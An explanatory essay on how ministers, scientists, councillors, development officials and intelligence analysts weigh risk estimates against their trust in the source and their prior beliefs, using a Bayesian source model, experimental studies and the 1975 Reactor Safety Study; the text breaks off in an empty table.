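# How experts and policymakers decide whether to believe estimates of technological risk

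## Two reasons to believe a risk estimate

A government minister who has to decide about a new technology usually learns of its dangers from a scientific adviser, a regulator, the company that makes it or a campaign group. Suppose an adviser tells the minister that the technology carries a high risk of a serious accident. The estimate comes from a long calculation or the judgement of a few specialists, and the minister has neither the training nor the time to redo the work. If accidents of this kind are rare enough, nobody will learn within the minister's career whether the estimate was right, but the minister still has to decide how much to believe it.

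A minister may believe an adviser's risk estimate because the minister thinks well of the adviser, or because the figure matches what the minister already thought. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have studied both reasons. Much of their work concerns how the two interact, since people's opinion of a speaker affects how they judge a claim, and the claim in turn affects their opinion of the speaker.

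A *risk estimate* is a stated probability or size of harm from a technology, or a stated capability from which people infer harm, such as a modified virus's ability to spread through the air. *Source trust* is the belief, held independently of the estimate's content, that whoever gives the estimate is competent and honest. *Prior belief* is how likely a person thought a claim was before receiving the new estimate, and *fit with prior belief* is how closely the estimate agrees with that belief. A minister who starts to doubt an adviser because of an alarming figure is therefore judging by fit with prior belief, even though their opinion of the adviser has changed.

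### A model of the source

*Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (Bovens and Hartmann, 2002) sets out a small model of this situation. The model is Bayesian, meaning it treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them by the rules of probability when new evidence arrives. Bovens and Hartmann developed it for faulty measuring instruments, then applied it to human testimony in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*.

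The source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source reports "high risk" with probability *a* and "low risk" otherwise, whatever the real risk is. The minister's prior probability that the risk is high is *h*. The model also assumes that the source's reliability is independent of the risk, so before the source reports, learning that it is reliable would not change the minister's belief about the risk.

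Now the source says "high risk". This can come about in three ways:

- The risk is high and the source is reliable, with probability $hr$.
- The risk is high and an unreliable source happens to say so, with probability $h(1-r)a$.
- The risk is low and an unreliable source says "high" anyway, with probability $(1-h)(1-r)a$.

(The fourth combination, a low risk and a reliable source, never produces this report.) The three add up to $hr+(1-r)a$. The minister's new belief that the risk is high is the share of that total that the first two cases make up:

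$$\text{belief} = \frac{h\,(r+(1-r)a)}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Only the first case contains a reliable source, so the minister's new trust in the source is

$$\text{trust} = \frac{hr}{hr+(1-r)a}$$

Two ministers might both trust the adviser at *r* = 0.6 and think that an unreliable adviser would be equally likely to say "high" or "low", so *a* = 0.5. The first has no view about the technology and starts at *h* = 0.5. After the adviser says "high", this minister thinks there is an 80% chance that the risk is high and still trusts the adviser at 60%. The second has good reason to think the technology is safe and starts at *h* = 0.05. After the same report, this minister thinks there is a 17% chance that the risk is high and trusts the adviser at only 13%.

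The second minister's trust in the adviser has fallen sharply after one sentence, even though both ministers began with equal trust, heard the same words and applied the same rule correctly. Neither is biased. Trust rises if *h* is greater than *a* and falls if *h* is smaller, so a listener thinks better of a source whose claim seemed more likely to be true than a random talker was to make it. The psychologist Jonathan Koehler found that scientists tend to rate a study as better made when its result matches their own view. This agreement effect therefore need not be a mistake.

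People do seem to revise their trust in this way, though the evidence is firmer for increases than for decreases. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) asked 131 people to rate the reliability of a series of speakers from 0 to 10, then gave them a claim by each speaker and asked again. For example, Michael, introduced as either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict, recommended treating a severe cough with either plenty to drink (an expected claim) or valium (an unexpected one). Expected claims raised the ratings by 0.45 points on average, and unexpected claims lowered them by 1.12. When the team repeated the study with 79 people from an online work platform, expected claims raised the ratings by 0.51, but unexpected claims lowered them by only 0.2, a drop too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

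### Counting the same surprise twice

Now that trust in the adviser has dropped to 13%, the second minister could easily make the mistake of giving the adviser's claim very little weight. The minister would put *r* = 0.13 into the belief formula with the original *h* of 0.05, which lowers belief from 17% to about 6%, almost where it was before the adviser spoke.

This counts the surprise twice. The 17% already reflects both the low prior and the chance that the adviser is unreliable. If the risk really is high, the adviser who said so is reliable with probability 75%. If the risk is low, the adviser said something false and is certainly unreliable. The overall probability that the adviser is reliable is therefore 75% of 17%, or 13%. The minister distrusts the adviser *because* the claim is probably false, so that distrust is not a further reason to think it false.

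| Prior belief | Belief after the report | Trust after the report | Belief if the surprise counts twice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 94% | 71% | 96% |
| 50% | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| 5% | 17% | 13% | 6% |

Hsiaw and Cheng (2016), in *Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement*, describe an error they call "pre-screening", in which a person uses an expert's statements to judge the expert's credibility, then uses the same statements again, weighted by that judgement, to form a belief. The error increases disagreement by making worried people more worried while leaving sceptical people nearly unmoved. In their model, people who pre-screen can disagree persistently because their first impressions of an expert differed or because they met the same experts in a different order, even when they share the same priors and information. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how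 often real people pre-screen.

An observer can't easily distinguish pre-screening from good reasoning. In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, Noor and Yang (2026) study an agent who follows the rules of probability but is unsure whether a source works as described. The agent grows suspicious of improbable messages, as anyone would of an email from a work acquaintance asking for money, and so shows a form of confirmation bias while remaining rational. An observer who sees a minister dismiss an alarming estimate therefore can't conclude that the minister made a mistake without knowing what the minister already thought of the technology and the adviser.

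The lowered trust also applies to the adviser's next report, but the minister can't simply rerun the formula with the updated numbers. Suppose the adviser looks again and still says "high risk", and that an unreliable adviser would pick an answer afresh each time. Calculating from both reports together, the second minister should now put the probability of high risk at 27%. A minister who instead starts from the revised values of 17% for belief and 13% for trust gets only 21%. This is too low because belief and trust were independent before the first report but are linked after it, and two separate numbers don't record that link. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe the general problem and show that step-by-step revision gives some reports too much weight and others too little, and makes the final belief depend on the order in which reports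 arrive. They also concede that people can hardly avoid it, since the alternative is to remember every past report and recompute from the beginning each time.

### Sources that gain from being believed

A *vested interest* is a source's gain from having a claim believed, whether or not the claim is true. In the model, it affects *a*, the probability that an unreliable source says "high risk". This probability is high for a firm that sells safety equipment or a campaign group that raises money by appealing to fear, and low for a company that sells the technology.

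The effect is easiest to see through the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a report of "high risk" it is

$$\frac{r+(1-r)a}{(1-r)a}$$

and multiplying a person's prior odds by it gives their new odds. Keep trust at *r* = 0.6. When *a* is 0.9 the ratio is about 2.7, when *a* is 0.5 it is 4, and when *a* is 0.1 it is 16. For the minister who started at 5%, the same two words lead to a belief of 12% if they come from a source with a stake in alarm, 17% from a source with no stake, and 46% from a source with a stake in reassurance. This is the ordinary idea that an admission against one's own interest carries more weight, with numbers attached. It works in the other direction too: if the campaign group with *a* = 0.9 reports that the risk is *low*, that report has a ratio of 16 in favour of safety.

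The ratio never falls to 1 in this model, however strong the source's interest. Even if an unreliable source would say "high risk" every time, the ratio at *r* = 0.6 is still 2.5, because there is a 60% chance that the source is reliable and would have said "low risk" had that been true. A source's profit from a claim is therefore a reason to discount the claim, but not to ignore it altogether. However, the model holds *r* fixed while *a* changes, and in practice a stake in the answer probably lowers *r* too, since people with something to sell are more likely to stop caring whether the claim is true. At *r* = 0.2 and *a* = 0.9 the ratio is only about 1.3, which for most purposes is almost no evidence.

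A known interest also makes trust easier to lose, because the source would have made the same claim anyway. Trust falls whenever *h* is below *a*, so a source with *a* = 0.9 loses some trust even with a listener who was already 80% convinced.

### Where the model is too simple

Real estimates are numbers. An adviser might say "one in ten thousand per year" when the minister had supposed one in a million, or one in five thousand. How well the estimate fits the minister's prior belief depends on how far apart the two figures are. A single word such as "high" covers figures that ought to affect belief and trust quite differently.

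Competent and honest analysts sometimes get hard questions wrong, but the model assumes that a reliable source never does. Bovens and Hartmann call this an idealization. Noor and Yang derive a general formula that relaxes it by mixing the source as advertised, which may itself make errors, with whatever the agent suspects is going on instead. If a reliable adviser gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the likelihood ratio in the main example drops from 4 to about 2.8. The overall pattern stays the same, but every report changes people's beliefs less.

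The model also doesn't account for sources that people regard as worse than random. In the model, a report of "high risk" can never *lower* anyone's belief that the risk is high. But Collins and colleagues found something like this drop in their experiments. When an unreliable speaker endorsed a claim, its average convincingness fell by 0.72 points on the ten-point scale in one study and by 1.73 in a second. An alternative model by the philosopher Erik Olsson can accommodate this because it gives each source a range of possible reliabilities, from always right through random to always wrong. Merdes and colleagues point out a drawback of Olsson's model, which is that someone may come to treat an honest source as a liar and take its reports as evidence for the opposite.

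The hardest question is how to estimate *r*. Merdes and colleagues distinguish two ways. One can compare a source's past reports with what later turned out to be true, as manufacturers can with pregnancy tests, or check whether the reports agree with one's current beliefs. The first way is much better, but it needs known outcomes, and there are hardly any for rare accidents and untried technologies. That leaves the second, in which trust in a source depends from the start on how well its reports fit prior beliefs. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) simulated agents who had to judge the quality of their own evidence and found conditions in which no strategy for doing so helps.

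The model also leaves out what people want to be true. *Motivated reasoning* is judging evidence by the conclusion one wants, as distinct from the conclusion one already thought likely. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026), a theoretical paper on how people choose between rival speakers, cites an experiment by Thaler in which subjects judged politically congenial news as more likely to come from a truthful source. Motivated reasoning can produce that pattern, but so can the arithmetic above, which involves no motive, whenever the congenial news is also the news that people thought more likely. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter has to find claims that people want to be true to different degrees but think equally probable, and ministers' briefing papers seldom contain such claims.

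### A test on climate scientists

In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) examined whether people revise a belief and their view of its source together. They chose climate change, a subject on which nearly everyone depends on specialists. They recruited 2,545 Americans, matched to the national population, and asked them to imagine surveys in which 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated their own belief in human-caused climate change from 0 to 100. They also rated the scientists who agreed, and separately those who dissented, on skill (the chance that an unbiased scientist could discern the truth) and bias (the chance that a scientist would state a position regardless of the evidence). Together, skill and bias correspond roughly to *r* in the model.

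The cleanest results come from the 847 people who received no other information. Each extra percentage point of consensus raised belief in human-caused climate change by 0.24 points on average. It also raised the perceived skill of the agreeing scientists by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Both increases make sense, since a field can reach near-unanimity because its members are good at finding the truth or because they all lean the same way, and high agreement is some evidence for each. Like the two ministers, Republicans and Democrats started far apart, with Republicans rating the dissenters as credible and Democrats the reverse, but revised their views in broadly similar ways.

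The share of the effect on belief that came through opinions of the scientists is less certain. Orchinik and colleagues put it at 45% in the main sample (their abstract says "up to about 40%"), and at 40% and 9% in two further samples. The 9% comes from the largest sample, 1,446 people in a preregistered study, so it would be unwise to rely on the higher figures.

Individual responses also varied a lot around the averages. When the imagined consensus rose from 97 to 99%, 54% of participants *lowered* their belief in climate change. Some of this must be noise, since a two-point step should barely change an answer on a hundred-point scale, and 42% of people lowered their belief even at the step from 50 to 75%. But people whose opinion of the agreeing scientists' skill dropped at a given step tended to lower their belief at the same step, so the falls were not all random. Changes in how people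 saw the scientists accounted for 12% of the variation in these step-by-step revisions, compared with 7% for age, sex, education, income, politics and general trust in academic scientists combined.

These results don't show whether perceived skill or belief came first. The 45% comes from a statistical model built on the assumption that perceived skill drives belief, but participants would give the same ratings if they first became more convinced and then thought better of the people who had been right. Better evidence comes from a randomized part of the study, in which another 837 participants read a paragraph on the long history and foundations of climate science before giving their ratings. They rated the agreeing scientists' skill about 2.1 points higher than the control group did, and their belief in climate change was about 2.4 points higher. This suggests that trust produces belief,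 although a paragraph about the foundations of a science may also persuade people of its conclusions directly. A different paragraph, on how scientific institutions restrain bias, probably raised perceived skill by a similar amount but had no clear effect on belief, and neither paragraph had much effect on perceived bias.

That study used an American sample and hypothetical consensus levels. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), by Većkalov and colleagues, tested real consensus messages on more than 10,000 people and found small shifts in belief. The messages worked best among people who had been less familiar with them, including those with lower trust in climate scientists. Low trust evidently did not stop people from responding to the messages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people first decide whom to trust and only then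 listen.

### Distrust as cause and as result

A minister who rejects a risk estimate often says that the people who produced it are not credible. Sometimes that distrust is the reason for the rejection. At other times the minister found the estimate unbelievable and trusted its producers less as a result. In either case, distrust and disbelief will appear together in a survey that measures both at the same time, so the survey can't show which caused the other. Researchers had this problem when they tried to work out the direction of causation from surveys on genetically modified food.

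The two cases can look alike in the model. The sceptical minister described earlier, with a prior of 5% and trust of 0.6, ended at 17% belief and 13% trust. A third minister starts with a higher prior, 15%, but regards the source as a professional alarmist, with *r* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.9. After the report, this minister also ends at 17% belief, with 2% trust. Both would tell an interviewer that they doubt the estimate and do not trust the people who made it. But if the same estimate had reached them only through a body that both ministers trusted at 0.6 and thought had no stake in the answer, the sceptical minister would still be at 17% belief, while the third would be at 41%.

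## Experiments on scientists, politicians and intelligence analysts

The sceptical minister reasonably lost faith in an adviser after one surprising report. Psychologists and political scientists have looked for similar behaviour in people who assess evidence for a living, often by giving them reports that are identical except for the result. If two groups of scientists read the same description of a method and rate it differently, the result must have affected their opinion of the method, though it is harder to say whether it should have.

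### Scientists and a telepathy experiment

*The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993) describes two studies. In the first, Koehler gave 297 advanced graduate students in the sciences background material that led them to favour one side of a scientific question, some more strongly than others, and then asked them to rate research reports. The students rated reports that agreed with their new belief as higher in quality, and the difference was larger among students with stronger beliefs. Because Koehler had supplied the beliefs, the effect can't be due to more careful students already holding different views.

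The second study used practising scientists on opposite sides of a real dispute over whether telepathy exists. Ersby (2013) describes it in a blog post, *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs*. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% (roughly 74) replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% (roughly 39) replied. Each received a report of a ganzfeld experiment, in which a person in mild sensory isolation tries to identify an image that someone elsewhere is looking at. Some reports described a good experiment and others a bad one, differing in such things as how the experimenters randomized the images and kept the two people apart. Koehler also varied whether the result favoured telepathy.

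Both groups rated experiments higher when the results supported their beliefs. The effect was somewhat larger among the sceptics, though the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). In their written comments, however, the sceptics criticized the good experiment less than the bad one, while the parapsychologists criticized both equally. Evidently, the sceptics still recognized differences in quality even though their beliefs affected their ratings.

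### Why a surprising result can count against a study

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a study is well made. A well-made study gets the right answer 90% of the time and a badly made one 60% of the time. If *p* is the reader's prior belief that telepathy is real, the chance of a positive result is $0.9p+0.1(1-p)$ from a well-made study and $0.6p+0.4(1-p)$ from a badly made one. After a positive result, the reader's new belief that the study is well made is

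$$\frac{0.9p+0.1(1-p)}{[0.9p+0.1(1-p)]+[0.6p+0.4(1-p)]}$$

A sceptic with *p* = 0.05 should put the chance that the study is well made at 25% after a positive result and 59% after a negative one. A believer with *p* = 0.8 should put it at 57% and 37%, and someone with *p* = 0.5 should stay at 50% after either result. The sceptic's two ratings differ more than the believer's only because the sceptic is surer. This would explain why strong beliefs produced a larger agreement effect among the students. It might also explain why the sceptics showed a larger effect than the parapsychologists, if the sceptics were also more certain.

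Koehler himself made a Bayesian case of this sort and concluded that the pattern in his data may be defensible, although he also gave reasons against scientists working this way. In support of the defence, the agreement effect was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the method, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomization was adequate. Readers can check the randomization in the report, so a study's result should have little effect on how they judge it. Overall quality also depends on things that no report shows, such as how carefully the experimenters followed their own procedure, and a surprising result is some evidence of problems with those.

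The defence therefore covers flaws that the reader can't see. It doesn't excuse pre-screening, in which the reader then uses the low mark as a further reason to reject the result. In scientific publishing, a reviewer and an editor can make this error together without either noticing. The reviewer lowers the mark for method because the result seems wrong, and the editor, who already doubted the result, takes the low mark as independent confirmation.

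### Journal reviewers and a typing error

In *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) tested reviewers by sending a short manuscript to 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, whose contributors generally favoured using rewards to change behaviour. He got 67 reviews back. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for doing puzzles makes them lose interest once the rewards stop, as critics of behaviourism claimed and behaviourists firmly denied. All the reviewers read the same introduction and method. Some then read data that supported the behaviourist view, while others read the same data with the labels on two curves swapped so that it contradicted that view. Other groups read no results, or mixed results with a discussion that favoured one side or the other.

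Because of a typing error, Mahoney's manuscript also said that the researchers had randomly divided eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The versions with a results table gave data for twelve children. Mahoney later counted how many reviewers had noticed the error.

| What the reviewer read | Method (0–6) | Recommendation (0–6) | Noticed the error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results supporting the behaviourist view | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
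| Results against it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, favourable discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unfavourable discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

The gap in method ratings between the first two groups is large but very uncertain, with Mahoney's confidence interval running from 0.34 to 3.78 points. The reviewers also marked down papers with mixed results, recommending them even less than papers that contradicted the reviewers' views. They barely agreed with one another about the method (the correlation was 0.03, when they had predicted about 0.7), so the ratings were a poor guide to quality whatever a paper's results.

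The difference in how many reviewers noticed the error is harder to defend than the difference in their ratings. The same error was printed in every reviewer's copy, and they could identify it without considering the result. A reviewer could reply that surprising papers seem more likely to contain flaws, so it makes sense to search them harder. That is reasonable for one reviewer with limited time. But an editor who receives a longer list of faults for the unwelcome paper will probably conclude that it is worse, when the reviewer only searched it harder. If a whole field reviews this way, errors will survive mainly in papers that support its prevailing views.

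Only 26 people read the two clear-cut versions, far too few to settle the size of the effect. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a later randomized trial by Emerson and colleagues with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Reviewers found more errors in a version that reported no difference between treatments than in an otherwise identical version with a positive finding, and they gave its methods lower scores. This repeats Mahoney's pattern, although the reviewers may have preferred positive findings whatever they believed about the treatment. Discover's *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?* describes a more recent preregistered field experiment that also found a preference for positive results, but not a huge one. The few earlier experiments had generally found larger effects, so Mahoney's gap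 is probably somewhat too large as well.

### Danish councillors and a sum

Prior beliefs can legitimately inform a judgement of a study's quality, but they should have no bearing on arithmetic. Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2017), in *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, tested 954 Danish city councillors, 39% of all those in the country, on questions with one correct answer. In one experiment the councillors saw a table of parents' opinions of two schools and had to say which school performed better on this information. At the first school 107 parents were satisfied and 32 were not; at the second, 47 were satisfied and 9 were not. The correct answer was the second school, with 84% satisfied against 77% at the first (the paper says 75%), although the first had more than twice as many satisfied parents.

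Some councillors saw the schools labelled "School A" and "School B", while others saw them labelled "public school" and "private school", a choice debated in Danish local politics. The team varied which school had the better figures, and ran a parallel experiment on road maintenance. Without the political labels, 73 to 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their views on private provision made no significant difference. With the labels, the estimated share of correct answers was 84 to 98% among councillors whose views the figures supported most, and 38 to 61% among those whose views they contradicted most. The effect of the labels was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. A sample of 1,006 Danish citizens showed a similar though slightly weaker pattern, so experience in office apparently did little to reduce the bias.

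Trust in the source can't explain this, because the councillors knew that the figures were fictitious. Baekgaard and colleagues can't entirely rule out that the councillors drew on their general knowledge of public and private schools, but they think this less likely because the question was only about the figures shown.

Like Mahoney's reviewers, the councillors may have checked the evidence more carefully when they disliked what it seemed to show. A quick look at the table suggests the wrong answer, since 107 is more than 47. A councillor who likes that answer can stop there, while one who dislikes it has a reason to work out the percentages. This would explain why labels helped one group and hurt the other, though the experiment didn't measure how carefully anyone checked.

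The team's last experiment varied the amount of evidence. Councillors compared a public and a private provider of rehabilitation after surgery, using one, three or five rows of figures that all favoured the same provider by about the same margin. Where the private provider was better, the gap in correct answers between its strongest supporters and strongest opponents grew from 28 to 50 percentage points with more rows, even though the extra evidence should have made the answer clearer to everybody. The gap grew mostly because councillors who liked the answer did better with more rows (from 77 to 92% correct), while the others' accuracy hardly changed.

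Baekgaard and colleagues argue that Bayesian updating can't produce this pattern, and they favour motivated reasoning as the explanation. The statistical support is thin, since the increase was significant only when comparing five rows with one, and only where the private provider was better. They also measured prior attitudes with an index that combined a belief (whether private firms do the work better and more cheaply) with a preference (whether the public sector should outsource more). A councillor with a high score might want public provision to win or only expect it to, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

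Two members of the team, Dahlmann and Petersen, say in *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs* that few Danish politicians could ignore unambiguous evidence for long and keep the credibility they need to win elections. A survey that takes a few minutes can't show such a long-term effect, so the results apply best to a politician's first reading of a new figure.

### Development officials and good news

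Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, came closer than the Danish team to separating what people want from what they expect. They studied 400 people, most of whom they met at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were government officials, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organizations. Ministers often learn about research from briefings by people like these.

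The respondents considered a hypothetical programme to raise school enrolment. They first assigned probabilities to a range of possible effects, which recorded both what they expected and how sure they were. They then saw invented results from two replications and assigned probabilities again. One of the results was two percentage points above or below the respondent's own average expectation, so good and bad news were equally far from each person's prior belief. Some respondents also saw narrow or wide confidence intervals, which are the ranges of effects compatible with each study's data.

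For beliefs that follow a bell curve, the rules of probability give the new expectation as

$$\text{new} = \text{old} + k\,(\text{result} - \text{old}), \qquad k=\frac{v_{\text{old}}}{v_{\text{old}}+v_{\text{result}}}$$

where *v* is the variance, a measure of uncertainty, of the old belief or of the result. An official might expect a gain of 2 points with a standard deviation of 1, then hear of a study that found 4. If the study's standard error is also 1, *k* is 0.5 and the official should now expect 3. If the standard error is 2, *k* falls to 0.2 and the official should expect only 2.4.

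The respondents departed from Bayesian updating by changing their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad news equally far from their prior beliefs, and by paying too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals. Vivalt and Coville calculate that in their setting the two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than a Bayesian with the same prior would, with a 95% interval that is 31% too narrow.

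Fit with prior belief can't easily explain the preference for good news, because the design held the distance from the prior constant. Respondents might still have favoured high results because they thought them more likely than equally distant low ones. Vivalt and Coville could not reject symmetry for at least 81% of the prior beliefs, but most people had used five or fewer of the fifteen available bins, too few to reveal much about a belief's shape. It is also unclear whether wishful thinking caused the preference. Officials who run such programmes did not differ significantly from researchers in either bias, although they might be expected to want the programmes to succeed more. There were so few officials, however, that the comparison could easily have missed a difference. *Belief updating*, a discussion paper from the WZB research institute in Berlin, found no such preference when people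 made financial judgements.

Before seeing the evidence, the officials expected larger effects than the researchers and were more certain of them, despite knowing less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville suggest that this difference comes more from the evidence each group had already seen than from how it handles new evidence. Their study concerned benefits, and nobody has shown that its findings also apply to estimates of danger. If they do, an official will respond more to a reassuring risk estimate than to an equally surprising alarming one.

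The neglect of confidence intervals is easier to reduce. People responded more appropriately to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of the equivalent interval, which suggests that many did not know how to use an interval.

### Intelligence analysts and two separate grades

Military intelligence services have long tried to keep source trust and fit with prior belief apart by grading them separately. British naval intelligence developed the method during the Second World War, and NATO adopted it, so people call it either the Admiralty Code or the NATO system. An officer who receives a report gives it a letter for the source and a number for the information. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, lists the grades that the US Army used:

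| Reliability of the source | Credibility of the information |
| --- | --- |
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtfully true |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: cannot be judged | 6: cannot be judged |

The letter grade depends mainly on how often the source's earlier reports turned out to be true. The number grade is the probability that the reported fact is true, given all other available information. These are *r* and *h* in the source model, and an analyst who has both can combine them without counting the report's improbability twice. The method fails if the officer gives a source a D because its latest report sounds improbable, since the improbability then lowers both grades.

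Samet describes an Army exercise in which Baker, McKendry and Mace found that 87% of graded reports had matching grades for source reliability and report credibility, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were graded B2. Some matching is natural, since reliable sources send more true reports, but with so many reports graded B2, officers were probably using it as a default. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course departed from the instructors' answer about 15% of the time for reliability and 49% for credibility.

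Samet studied how readers interpret the grades by asking 37 Army captains near the end of their intelligence training to compare pairs of graded reports and assign probabilities to them. Only about a quarter treated the two scales, reliability and credibility, as independent. The others assumed that a report graded well on one scale would probably be graded well on the other. The captains gave much more weight to credibility than to reliability when judging whether a report was true, and they differed widely in the probability they attached to a given grade. A commander who reads "C3" may therefore understand something quite different from what the analyst meant.

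The heavier weight on credibility need not be a mistake. Suppose A and E stand for trust of 0.9 and 0.1, 1 and 5 stand for prior beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1, and an unreliable source is equally likely to call a claim true or false. By the source model, an analyst should believe a report graded A5 at 68% and one graded E1 at 92%. An unreliable source adds little to what the analyst already knows, but it doesn't cancel the confirmation from other sources.

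Conflicting grades seem to confuse people. In experiments published in 2023, Mandel, Irwin and colleagues asked small groups of professional analysts how likely information was to be accurate, given its two grades, and repeated some of the questions. The analysts answered less consistently for conflicting pairs such as A5 and E1 than for matching pairs such as A1 and E5. The team's measure of consistency may explain part of this difference, because it tends to show smaller errors for very high and very low probabilities, where the matching pairs fall. Unlike Samet, the team found no sign that analysts weighted one scale more than the other.

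*A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024), a paper on repairing the system, concludes from such experiments that officers misunderstand the scales and don't follow the instruction to keep them separate. Better training might help with that, but it wouldn't fix a weakness in the credibility scale itself. NATO's 2003 standard gave a 5 to information that contradicted earlier reports and a 6 to new information that officers couldn't compare with anything. The first correct warning of an unfamiliar danger will therefore usually get a poor rating, however good its source. A false story can also get a 1, the best rating, if several sources repeat it, a problem that Samet also raised.

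Samet recommended replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. Commanders would no longer have to combine a letter and a number, or disagree over what "probably" means. But a commander who saw only "20%" couldn't tell whether the analyst doubted the source or found the claim implausible, and so wouldn't know whether to ask a different source or re-examine the prior belief.

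## The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

In reactor safety, as in intelligence work, a single probability can obscure the reasoning behind it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core meltdown at an American nuclear reactor at about one in 20,000 per year, but even expert reviewers found its calculations hard to trace. The study, usually called WASH-1400 after its document number, was the first full *probabilistic risk assessment* of nuclear reactors, a method that calculates the chance of an accident by combining the failure rates of a system's parts. Within five years the NRC had endorsed the study, withdrawn support for its main result and begun to return to its method.

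### Why the Atomic Energy Commission wanted a number

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which started the study, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1957 one of its laboratories had estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage, but nobody could calculate how likely such an accident was. Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that opponents of nuclear power often cited the death estimate, and the AEC could only answer that its experts thought the probability very low. In 1965 the AEC updated the estimates but didn't publish them. The new figures were worse, with perhaps 45,000 deaths, because reactors had become larger.

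Early attempts to estimate the probability of a major accident had failed. One contractor, using very little data, estimated one major accident per 500 years of reactor operation, or two a year in a fleet of 1,000 reactors. A second method, which relied partly on judgement, gave figures between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The AEC's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless.

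When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the 1965 update, the AEC refused but promised a new study. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC ran the daily work. The AEC's general manager hoped the study would "bury" the 1957 report. Commissioner James Ramey was more nervous and said he opposed the study if it showed the loss of even one life. He agreed to the full project in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the chance of a meltdown with serious health consequences at one in a million. Rasmussen had done little of the detailed analysis by then. Ramey also added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones, which became the study's executive summary.

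The AEC had a vested interest in reassuring results, but the study also produced alarming ones. Its 1974 draft estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor per year, far above the one in a million that regulators usually assumed. It also found that most meltdowns would do little harm to the public. The first finding deserved more belief than the second because it went against the AEC's interest.

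### How fault trees combine failure rates

No commercial reactor of this type had melted down, so Rasmussen's team couldn't estimate the probability of a meltdown from past cases. It did have data on failures of pumps, valves and pipes, and on mistakes by operators and maintenance staff. The team used two kinds of diagram to combine these data. An *event tree* starts from an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens next if each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts from the failure of one system and works backwards to the component failures that could cause it.

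The branches of a fault tree meet at AND gates, where every component must fail, and OR gates, where one failure is enough. Suppose a cooling system has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, and each pump fails to start one time in 100. The system fails only if both pumps fail, so this is an AND gate:

$$0.01\times0.01=0.0001$$

The system fails one time in 10,000. If it needed both pumps, the gate would be an OR gate and the system would fail about one time in 50.

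Multiplying the two rates is only correct if the pumps fail independently. They might not, for example if the same technician services both of them wrongly. Suppose that such a *common cause* disables both pumps one time in 1,000, and that each pump otherwise fails by itself 0.9% of the time. Each still fails about one time in 100 overall, but the chance that both fail is now

$$0.001+0.999\times0.009^2\approx0.00108$$

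or about one in 925. The system has become nearly eleven times more likely to fail, although the record of either pump looks the same as before. A third pump would hardly help. With independent failures it would reduce the chance of losing all the pumps to one in a million, but a common cause that disables all three would keep it at about one in 1,000.

An event tree then multiplies this result by the frequency of the initial failure. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation, the pumps fail to prevent a meltdown once in 10 million years without the common cause and about once in 925,000 years with it.

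The answer therefore depends heavily on the rate of shared failures, which is often the hardest to measure. This probably explains much of an earlier dispute over how often a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed. General Electric, which sold reactors, claimed the chance of failure was less than one in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, put it at about one in 1,000. Epler had allowed for shared causes of failure, such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects. One such defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor.

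### What the executive summary claimed

The summary gave the chance of a meltdown as one in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the AEC expected by about 1980. It added that the most likely meltdown would kill less than one person. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for a car accident. Its best-known comparison was with meteorites:

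| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
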